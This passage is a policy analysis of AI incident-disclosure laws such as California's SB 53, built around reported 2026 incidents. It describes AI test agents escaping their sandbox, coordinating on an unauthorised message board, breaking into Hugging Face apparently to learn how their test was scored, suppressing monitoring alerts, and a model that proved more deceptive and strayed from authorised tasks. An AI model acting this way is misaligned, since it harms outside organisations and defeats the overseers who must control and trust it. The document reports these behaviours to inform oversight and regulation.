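OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for extra safeguards against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026). If the allegation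 is true, OpenAI violated SB 53, which requires the company to follow its framework.

OpenAI said it had complied. It argued that the framework required the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the same documents, disagreed that they were ambiguous.

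The Midas Project argued that the release broke the framework however autonomous the model was. OpenAI said whether it did so depended on the model's autonomy, which the company admitted it had no definitive way to assess. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, the state would have to disprove a judgement based on tests the company had chosen.

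The timing of the clarification also matters. A company must publish a justification when it changes its framework, but it can argue that a clarification changes nothing. If it can settle the meaning of an unclear promise on the day it releases a model, it has almost as much freedom as if it had never made the promise. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

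Disclosure helped an outside group find a possible violation within about a week of the release, by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it did. The group could not sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The public therefore couldn't tell whether the state had cleared OpenAI, was still looking into the complaint or had ignored it.

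That silence also left other developers without guidance on how clear a promise must be before California will enforce it. A regulator with rulemaking power could have answered the question for every company, but SB 53 gives nobody that power over frameworks. An auditor could have checked whether OpenAI ran its autonomy tests properly, but could not have decided which reading of the framework was legally correct.

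Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 asks for so little. The dispute can also be read more charitably, since OpenAI had at least written a rule specific enough to argue about. Punishing OpenAI without also requiring more detail from its competitors would have encouraged all of them to write less.

### The order of disclosure after the Hugging Face break-in

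In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

The table shows how the public learned about this and related events. The July entries come from KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* and Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Most of the later ones come from Boone's article, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The September entry comes from press reports cited in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit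 by four nonprofit groups.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An automated attacker had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | In a separate case, an unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to a public website | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| August | The agents had worked together through message boards | OpenAI staff, at a security conference |
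| 26 August | A fuller account of the attack, including the damage to OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI |
| 23 September | OpenAI's agents had also tried to break into four other targets | News organisations |
| Early October | Agents in internal use at OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI |
| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times and had published 27 cases | California's attorney general |

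Hugging Face, the victim, published its account of the attack five days before OpenAI did. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding it. But the first warning came from a company that has no reporting role under the frontier AI laws. SB 53 requires reports from the developer whose model causes an incident, and in this case the developer learned of the attack after the victim did.

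The economics of self-reporting would predict a fairly prompt announcement from OpenAI. Once Hugging Face had published, OpenAI could expect somebody to trace the attack to its models, so silence would have delayed exposure by a few days at most. Silence is safer for a company when an incident has no outside victim. OpenAI did publish its October finding about disabled monitoring, which counts in its favour, but several states were already investigating the company by then.

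The first accounts were also incomplete. Hugging Face published its post before it knew whether anyone had taken customer data, and later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The post described thousands of automated actions within hours, whereas California says the attack lasted two and a half days. A law with a short reporting deadline therefore needs to require companies to update their reports, or officials will be relying on early, incomplete information.

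### Whether anyone had to tell the state

According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. That conclusion is probably right, but the statute's definition leaves some doubt.

Most of the definition clearly does not fit. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require an injury, and none was reported. SB 53 treats an autonomous cyberattack as potentially catastrophic, but five datasets amount to far less than $1 billion in damage.

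KQED's summary leaves out the one category that requires no injury, which covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The exclusion for tests is part of this category and is narrower than KQED suggests. It exempts only tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. If the agents deceived OpenAI about what they were doing, the company couldn't easily claim the exclusion.

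The state would still have to prove that the agent deceived someone and that the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent can defeat a control by escaping a test environment without misleading anyone, so OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have advised that no report was due. The law is badly drafted for its purpose because it leaves unclear whether the best-known loss-of-control incident of the year had to be reported.

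The October finding fits the definition better. The agents suppressed monitoring alerts, which interfered with what their developer could see, and they were in internal use, so the exclusion for tests might not apply. OpenAI may have sent the state a confidential report about them, but the public has no way to check. KQED noted that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities about the July attack, but a company can do that without making a formal report under SB 53.

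The June federal draft left deception out of its definition of an incident, so it lacked the only category in California's law that might have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the attack would not have counted as a catastrophe, but officials could have asked whether further testing of the same models risked one. If the Secretary of Commerce had found that risk imminent, an emergency order could have suspended the tests.

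Reporting deadlines would have mattered less, because the attack was over before any report would have been due. If the attack had been reportable and OpenAI had learned of it on 16 July, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 19 July, two days before the company's public announcement. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 31 July, ten days after the announcement.

### The signs before the attack

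An earlier report could have helped. In his November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs showing that agents had already escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

If OpenAI staff saw the signs and carried on, a broader definition of an incident, with a penalty for not reporting, might have brought the problem to officials before July. If nobody noticed the signs, no reporting rule would have helped, because a company can't report what it hasn't detected. A nonprofit law group that sued OpenAI in September alleges that the company knew, according to the headline of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging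 Face is more consistent with staff having missed the signs, though the company could have known about the earlier escapes and still been surprised by the attack.

New York's deadline partly addresses this problem. It runs from when a company has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company that ignored clear signs could miss it. But the rule applies only to events that meet the state's definition, and it doesn't require companies to look for signs.

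On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team proposed a remedy for the detection problem. It asked California to strengthen SB 53 by making developers watch new models, while training and testing them, for serious incidents such as a model hacking into other computers or obtaining confidential data. The team also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules at every stage of development. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

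Both requests go beyond disclosure and could be expensive. OpenAI said its new security measures required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company therefore has a reason to want the law to impose those costs on its competitors too.

That reason can be both selfish and sound. Darren Kimura, who heads the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect established companies from smaller ones that can't afford them, but that the protections might be necessary. The first concern is weaker while SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would grow if California extended the new duties to smaller developers. OpenAI's request is still useful evidence about disclosure, because the company with the most direct experience of the failure asked for more than better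 reporting.

### What METR found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR also concluded that the agents seemed to have gone after Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had given a different explanation in July, saying that the models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, according to KQED. Hugging Face's own investigation likewise pointed to an attempt to obtain answers, Xinhua reported.

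The difference affects what a developer should fix. If agents steal answers, the company can move the answers somewhere safer. That won't help much if agents go to great lengths to find out how they are being judged, and the same motive could appear in any task with a score. An official who had only the developer's first account might have accepted the simpler fix.

No US law required OpenAI to give METR access, but the incident was so public that OpenAI had good reason to want an independent account. In a statement to Boone, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" as evidence of openness. A developer would have much less reason to give outsiders access after a less visible incident.

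### The states turn to general law

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They demanded that the company preserve its records, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show it could test safely. California, New York and Illinois did not sign, so none of the signatories had a frontier disclosure law to enforce. The fifteen cited consumer protection and data privacy statutes instead.

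On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena on the 30th, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Bonta sued on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both are much older and more general than SB 53, which is not named on the first page of the complaint. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, California can use it to enforce other statutes, and could argue that a breach of SB 53 was also unfair competition. Bonta's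 allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" resembles a claim under SB 53. But the state can win without SB 53 if it proves that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, deceptive or a nuisance.

The general laws have practical advantages for the state. It would be enough to show that a customer relied on OpenAI's assurances about ordinary security. The state wouldn't have to show that an incident met the narrow definition in SB 53, or that a misleading statement concerned catastrophic risk. It can also ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. If the court agrees, it will have imposed something close to a substantive safety duty after an accident, but only on OpenAI and not on its competitors.

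The fines are harder to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every customer who saw a misleading statement could make the total enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices.

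OpenAI disputes the suit. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that California appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand it. The first point has some merit, because the nonprofit groups had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business by the time California sued. Their examples include a false tip that an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder.

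The state gives a very different account of OpenAI's openness. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, as Johnson reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims yet, but if they are accurate, OpenAI gave investigators material it had already published instead of what they had asked for.

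Even so, OpenAI told the state during the investigation about more than 80 losses of control, of which it had voluntarily published 27. The unpublished ones may have been minor, and the two counts may use slightly different definitions. But officials needed their power to demand answers to learn the total, because SB 53's incident reports had not provided it.

The June draft would have blocked state laws that "specifically regulate" the development of AI models. A general ban on unfair business practices doesn't specifically regulate AI development, so Bonta could probably have brought much the same suit even if Congress had passed the draft and displaced SB 53. The draft would therefore have weakened the legal response to the year's most serious incident less than opponents of preemption might expect.

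Still, any part of the suit that borrowed from SB 53 would have been preempted along with it. OpenAI could also have argued that an order to change how it tests models amounted to regulating development, which Congress had forbidden states to do. The cigarette companies had some success with this kind of preemption defence. Under the July text, OpenAI could have objected to any court order requiring it to report incidents to the state, since the clause barred new state reporting duties about catastrophic risk.

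### The release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

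Disclosure laws are meant to encourage developers to hold back finished models for safety reasons, so this case would be good evidence for such laws if disclosure had caused it. SB 53 could have contributed in several ways. To release the model, OpenAI would have had to publish a report summarising its risk assessments, and a poor alignment result would have attracted attention. If OpenAI's framework required a certain result before release, releasing the model without that result would have been a violation. Staff preparing the report would also have had to write down a problem they might otherwise have explained away.

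The decision can't be traced to the disclosure law. The public explanation mentions only the company's own standards, and there were other strong reasons for caution. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company two months earlier. Fifteen attorneys general had told OpenAI to stop risky tests, Alabama had issued a subpoena, and California was investigating. The federal government had also been blocking releases by other means.

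OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February makes it less likely that SB 53 played a large role. The law already applied to OpenAI then, and the company relied on a disputed reading of its own framework to release the model. By September the law had not changed, but OpenAI had been through the attack and its aftermath. The comparison is only suggestive because the models' problems also differed, but it points to the incidents and investigations as the more important cause.

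Published frameworks may deserve somewhat more credit for an earlier pause. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, OpenAI said that an upcoming model called Astra had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. If that threshold was the one in its Preparedness Framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to do whatever the framework promised. In that case, the company had set a limit in advance, publicly acknowledged reaching it and changed its plans, as supporters of disclosure hope companies with frameworks will do. But this pause also happened within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face.

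Because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, SB 53 didn't entitle the public to a report on it. The state should receive a confidential summary of the model's risks if staff continued to use it. Everyone else depended on what the newspaper found out and what OpenAI chose to confirm. When OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, readers of its system card had no legally required report on the rejected model to compare it with.

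### Incidents that stay private

A single incident can expose a gap in a rule. If 700 agents can attack another company and the developer can plausibly conclude that it doesn't have to report the attack to the state, the rule's definition is too narrow, even if such attacks turn out to be rare. Legislators can fix the definition without waiting for more cases.

Estimating how often developers keep incidents to themselves is much harder, because the known cases are not a fair sample. Hugging Face is a technology company that detected the intrusion, understood it and had strong reasons to publish. The nonprofit groups' complaint also lists an attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library. A library with a small technical staff might not notice an intrusion, or might notice it but not suspect an AI company.

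KQED observed in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. The others may have had better controls, found incidents without disclosing them, or not looked. If OpenAI noticed half of its losses of control, its 80 known cases would imply about 160 in total, of which the public had heard of 27, or 17 percent. A competitor that also had 160 but noticed only 16 and published none would look safer than OpenAI.

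The larger totals don't settle the matter either. According to the nonprofit groups, the companies were reportedly investigating dozens of such events, then hundreds, then thousands. Some of that growth must come from companies searching harder, and some from counting milder events, such as a model getting past the paywall on a newspaper's or government website. A loss of control that lets an agent past a paywall is much less serious than one that gives it administrator access to a developer's own systems.

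A usable estimate would require searching every developer's records for events that meet the same definition, with roughly the same effort. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that a company can run such a search on a large scale. For the results to be comparable, an outsider would have to design the search and check how each company carried it out, but a disclosure-only law gives no outsider the right to do either.

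## Who reads the disclosures and what they do with them

Anyone can read a developer's safety framework and model reports, but only officials see its incident reports and its summaries of the risk from models it uses internally. While amending SB 53, California's legislators made confidential some material that would have been public. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models used internally, according to the State Assembly's committee analysis.

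The table lists the main audiences for both kinds of disclosure.

| Audience | What it receives | Relevant expertise | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Confidential incident reports and internal-risk summaries | Mainly cybersecurity | Review reports and pass them to other officials |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Published documents and any reports California passes on | Testing AI models | Test models with a developer's consent; advise other officials |
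| Attorneys general and courts | Published documents and whatever subpoenas produce | Law and investigation | Impose penalties and order changes |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever access a developer grants | Testing AI models and safeguards | Publish their findings |
| Watchdog groups and journalists | Published documents and leaks | Varies widely | Create publicity and file complaints |
| Investors and insurers | Published documents and whatever they negotiate | Finance | Refuse money or cover, or charge more |
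| Business customers | Published documents and contract terms | Their own use of the model | Change supplier |
| Rival developers | Published documents | The highest outside the company | Fix their own systems; copy or criticise |
| Employees | Inside knowledge | The highest of all | Warn officials or resign |
| Legislators | Published documents, briefings and a yearly state summary | Usually limited | Hold hearings and pass laws |

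Download counts would be poor evidence of how disclosures are used, because one lawyer in an attorney general's office can matter more than thousands of curious visitors. Hearings, court filings and policy changes are better evidence that somebody read a disclosure and used it.

### The office that receives California's notices

Cal OES, best known for dealing with fires, floods and earthquakes, assigned the AI reports to its cybersecurity centre, which runs a secure portal for them. Both developers and members of the public can use the portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The centre's staff know about computer intrusions, which is more useful for assessing an agent that hacks another company than for judging whether a model could help make a pathogen.

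The office has begun to hire people who know the subject, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53. But the companies recruit from the same small pool. Another of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

On 10 August, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked at a hearing whether the portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director responsible for the centre, replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, and that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had not met the reporting threshold. He gave no number in that answer, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The portal may have been empty because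 no event fitted the law's narrow definition, or Snow may have preferred not to discuss the reports it held. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported. Journalists can't find out through a records request, because the reports are exempt.

Snow acknowledged that the summer's intrusions had come to light through voluntary public disclosure rather than a reporting duty. In response to these disclosures, Cal OES briefed frontier developers on their obligations under SB 53 and started writing procedures for responding to a serious report. It was still writing them in August, which suggests it had no settled plan during the law's first seven months.

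Bauer-Kahan's questions also showed how easily officials can overlook part of the definition. The law's test, as described in that exchange, involved 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars of damage. Neither Bauer-Kahan nor Snow mentioned the category for models that deceive their developers, which requires no injury and might have covered the attack. If the office that receives the reports reads the definition that narrowly, developers have little reason to read it more broadly.

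The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in California's register of required reports. It will be anonymous, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) pointed out for CalMatters. There are so few frontier developers that even a moderately detailed description would identify the company, so the office will probably keep its wording general. If the summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether there were none, developers failed to report them, or the definition excluded them.

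The AI summary may also be late. Margolis, in *After disasters, California mandates timely reports*, found that Cal OES was years overdue on more than 100 reports that the law required after past disasters. Disaster reviews are a different kind of work, so this is weak evidence about the AI summary, but it shows that the office can miss a statutory deadline by years.

### Collecting reports and investigating them

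A notice under SB 53 can be very short. A developer could meet the law's requirements by writing that on 3 March a model in internal use deceived staff and switched off a monitoring system, that this materially increased catastrophic risk, and that engineers turned the monitoring back on. An official would still want to know how long the monitoring was off, what the model did during that time and whether the company was still running it.

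SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to make developers answer questions. The office must review developers' reports, but a developer that learns more can choose whether to amend its report, according to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The office can send a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but it doesn't have to, even if the report is alarming. Its most useful step would probably be to alert the attorney general, who can issue subpoenas and sue.

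Daniel Parshall, who founded the Canary Institute for AI Policy and praised the July FRONTIER Act in endorsements collected by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, compares this arrangement with aviation, where one body collects reports and another investigates. Pilots and mechanics can report near misses confidentially to NASA, and those who report promptly almost always escape discipline. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand documents and testimony. Parshall gives this system much of the credit for there being only about one fatal crash per 100 million commercial flights, although better aircraft and training must account for part of it.

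Parshall objects that the July bill would have created an office to receive mandatory incident reports but no investigators, since the office would have had no subpoena power. The same is true of SB 53. Aviation also has a third body, the Federal Aviation Administration, which can require the changes that the NTSB can only recommend. A disclosure-only AI law would supply at most the office that receives reports.

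Adding investigators would help less than it does in aviation. The NTSB learns about a plane crash whether or not the airline wants it to, because there is wreckage and the passengers have families. An AI office would learn about a purely internal failure only from the developer or someone who worked there. California obtained the figure of more than 80 losses of control by subpoena, but only after Hugging Face had made one attack public.

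Aviation's safety reporting system receives reports from thousands of individuals who each risk little by doing so, while SB 53 puts the reporting duty on a few companies for which reporting is much riskier. An AI counterpart to the aviation system would need to collect reports from individual engineers and protect them from retaliation. California's portal accepts their reports, but the statute permits, rather than requires, the office that runs it to review reports from the public.

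An investigating body also needs a secure legal basis. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate hacking as the NTSB investigates crashes. In its 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board identified specific failures by the company. But the board had no subpoena power and was not established by statute. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo while it was investigating a Chinese breach of US telephone networks.

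### Warnings that other developers could use

The clearest case of a reader changing its own conduct is Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had led the company to search its own test logs, where it found the first three of its models' break-ins. Guru said Anthropic immediately halted its testing, notified the organisations and asked an outside group to review the break-ins.

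Rival developers understand an incident like this better than most officials do. They can check their own systems the same day and fix a fault without anyone's permission. But Anthropic could respond only because the attack was public. If a developer reported a similar failure only to Cal OES, its competitors would have no reason to look for the same fault. The statute's list of officials who may receive a report does not include other developers. A yearly summary would have been far too slow, because the first one is due more than five months after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July.

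Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to report, but it keeps the information from the readers best able to use it. A federal law could reduce this problem by requiring the office that receives the reports to promptly send every frontier developer a technical warning that doesn't name the source. Governments already circulate warnings about ordinary software flaws this way, and California's cybersecurity centre shares threat information with other state bodies.

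### Officials who can impose a cost

Attorneys general have the most direct power over a developer. In November, the California Attorney General filed a complaint against OpenAI that uses the company's public assurances as evidence. OpenAI had said that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, which the state argues was misleading. Supporters of disclosure predict that companies' published statements will be used against them in court in this way. But the state turned to the assurances only after it had begun investigating the attack, and nothing in the complaint suggests that a lawyer had read them beforehand and noticed a problem.

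New York's and Illinois's offices will have no notices to act on until January. New York will then be able to use its rulemaking power to do more about a worrying notice than Cal OES can.

CAISI's staff know how to test models, so they could judge a technical notice better than a general emergency office. CAISI can currently read what developers publish and whatever California chooses to forward. A federal law could make a real difference by sending notices to people with the right skills, even if it required no new information. The benefit would depend on whether those people could demand more detail and whether anyone with power had to listen to them.

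Legislators seem to learn about frontier AI mostly from conversations. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who led the August hearing, said members keep up through a national committee of state legislators, regular contact with the companies' representatives, and briefings. Irwin also suggested inviting Cal OES to brief members, but did not mention frameworks or model reports in that answer. Company representatives choose what to emphasise in a briefing, so a legislator who relies on them is less protected from selective disclosure than one whose staff read the documents.

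Irwin had scheduled the hearing before the incidents became news, but members used it to question OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Bauer-Kahan said the companies' voluntary accounts would probably be more useful to the state than anything it would get under SB 53. Jeff Gonzalez, another member, complained that legislators were hearing about problems only after they happened. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records and received little, according to Mission Local. Unlike a congressional committee, individual members can't subpoena records.

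California Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the year's revelations within about two months. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, cites apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons and cases of agents defeating their developers' security. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. In November, after consulting Cal OES, the state proposed wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

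*Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. California's response partly fits that description. Officials learned from disclosures and then proposed stronger rules, but the disclosures they are known to have learned from were mostly public accounts that SB 53 had not required. This is stronger evidence for publishing incidents than for the system of confidential notices.

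### Evaluators, watchdogs and employees

Outside evaluators are the most expert readers without a commercial stake, and METR's reviews led Anthropic to correct what it had published. Their influence depends on access, which developers can restrict. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They could explain what the agents did, but not what managers knew or when they knew it.

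Evaluators also rely on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One of the three said they had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other staff may now tell evaluators less.

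Employees can compare a published framework with what happens inside the company, which no outsider can do. SB 53 protects some people who report a danger, but its final amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that other late changes narrowed the protected group further and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies have publicly signed a letter calling for slower development, and California's complaint quotes a warning about loss of control from current and former OpenAI staff. They could give these warnings from their own experience, without any published report.

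Watchdog groups provide the best evidence that somebody reads the required documents closely. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, which had already challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, then looked for these tiers in the company's model reports. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) wrote in September that the reports for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers.

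OpenAI had assessed the models under its separate Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. Finding the omission took persistence more than technical skill, since a reader only had to look for a missing rating. Readers could identify the omission only because OpenAI had made a specific promise.

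Journalists brought this complaint to a wider public, and they have also found incidents that no company had announced. Reuters, for example, linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May through its own investigation rather than from a model report. Such stories can prompt an official inquiry, but a company can ignore bad press if its customers and regulators also ignore it.

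### Customers, investors and insurers

Business customers can refuse to buy, but the most useful information for them is often about their own exposure. On 30 September OpenAI said it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations after its models got past security controls or otherwise affected online services, Duball reported. A company that receives such a notice can check its records and fix the weakness, whereas a general statement about risk in a model report doesn't show it where to look.

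Some customers learn more from using a model than from reading about it. Thomas McClellan of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks told the August hearing that his company had used early access to a frontier model to scan 130 of its products. The scan found 26 vulnerabilities, and the company stopped producing software until it had fixed them. This was an expensive response to evidence of a dangerous ability, but it protected the company's own products and cost the developer nothing.

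Investors and insurers could put more pressure on developers. An insurer might refuse to cover a company that hasn't had an outside audit, or charge more if the company's published framework sets no limits on internal use of its models. The insurer could start with that framework and demand further documents as a condition of cover. Evidence of this would appear in policy wording and underwriting forms.

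Insurers and shareholders have stronger incentives to prevent ordinary accidents than to limit catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion in damage or $100 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested. So both have reason to care how likely a large accident is, but much less reason to care how much worse it could get.

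### When a few expert readers are enough

Defenders of disclosure can argue that a few expert readers are enough, because they can tell everyone else what they find. That would answer the common objection that hardly anyone reads long technical documents. The Midas Project's work supports the argument, since one small group found a gap that ran through the reports for three releases.

After experts find a problem, officials still have to act on it. In an example with invented numbers, three experts read a report independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of noticing a serious fault. The chance that at least one of them notices it is about 94 percent. If officials then penalize the developer in one case out of ten, the fault leads to a penalty about 9 percent of the time. Doubling the number of experts raises this only to 10 percent, while doubling the officials' chance of acting raises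 it to 19 percent.

The known cases follow this pattern. Anthropic revised its documents after METR reviewed them because it had invited the review and was willing to make changes. Anthropic also acted on what it read about OpenAI's incident because it could fix its own systems. The Midas Project needed either OpenAI or the state to act on its complaints. OpenAI rejected both complaints, and California sued only after the Hugging Face attack, which non-experts could recognise as serious.

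The reply also applies only to published documents. Cal OES may be the only reader of a confidential notice, so watchdogs, evaluators and competitors can't make up for weaknesses in its review. A federal law that sent the same notices to another office without specialists or investigators would add little. It would do more if it sent them to people who can test the model, let them demand the records behind the notice, and required them to refer serious cases to an official who can order a change.

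## Whether warnings would come early enough to act on

A warning that reaches the right official is useful only if there is still time to act on it. How much time remains depends partly on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, companies would release many models of gradually increasing ability, and some would probably do limited harm years before any could cause a catastrophe. People who work on AI risk call such harm a warning shot if it is alarming enough to show that a danger is real. In a fast takeoff, the same progress might take months, and most of it could happen inside one company before outsiders noticed.

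Some catastrophes could happen without very advanced AI, so a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee a long warning. A criminal might make a pathogen with help from a model that is still worse than people at most jobs. The warning could be a test result published a year earlier, or there could be none.

### The timing condition

Having to publish may make a developer more careful straight away. Disclosure can also help by leading to stronger rules later, but only if

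T > d + u + l + c

where T is the time from the first visible sign of a danger to the catastrophe, d is the delay before someone reports the sign, u is the time officials need to understand it, l is the time Congress needs to pass a law, and c is the time companies have to comply.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act suggests values for two of these. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. Counting from enactment, officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If Congress passed a new safety law after a warning and set the same deadlines, c would be 12 months, including the time to write the rules.

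The other two values are guesses. Three months for understanding is roughly in line with METR's work in 2026. METR took a few weeks to explain the Hugging Face attack and about four months to publish its view on whether Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Twelve months for lawmaking is optimistic because most past disclosure bargains took longer, though Congress acted within days of WorldCom's collapse.

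The total is about 27 months. The table compares it with the totals for three other starting points, for gaps of 6, 24 and 60 months between the first sign and the catastrophe. The first row assumes that a company with no duty to report discloses the sign after two months. The third row assumes six months to write rules under an existing law and three months to comply.

| In place when the sign appears | Total delay | 6-month gap | 24-month gap | 60-month gap |
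|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 months | Too late | Too late | In time |
| A duty to report | 27 months | Too late | Too late | In time |
| A duty to report, and officials who can write safety rules | 12 months | Too late | In time | In time |
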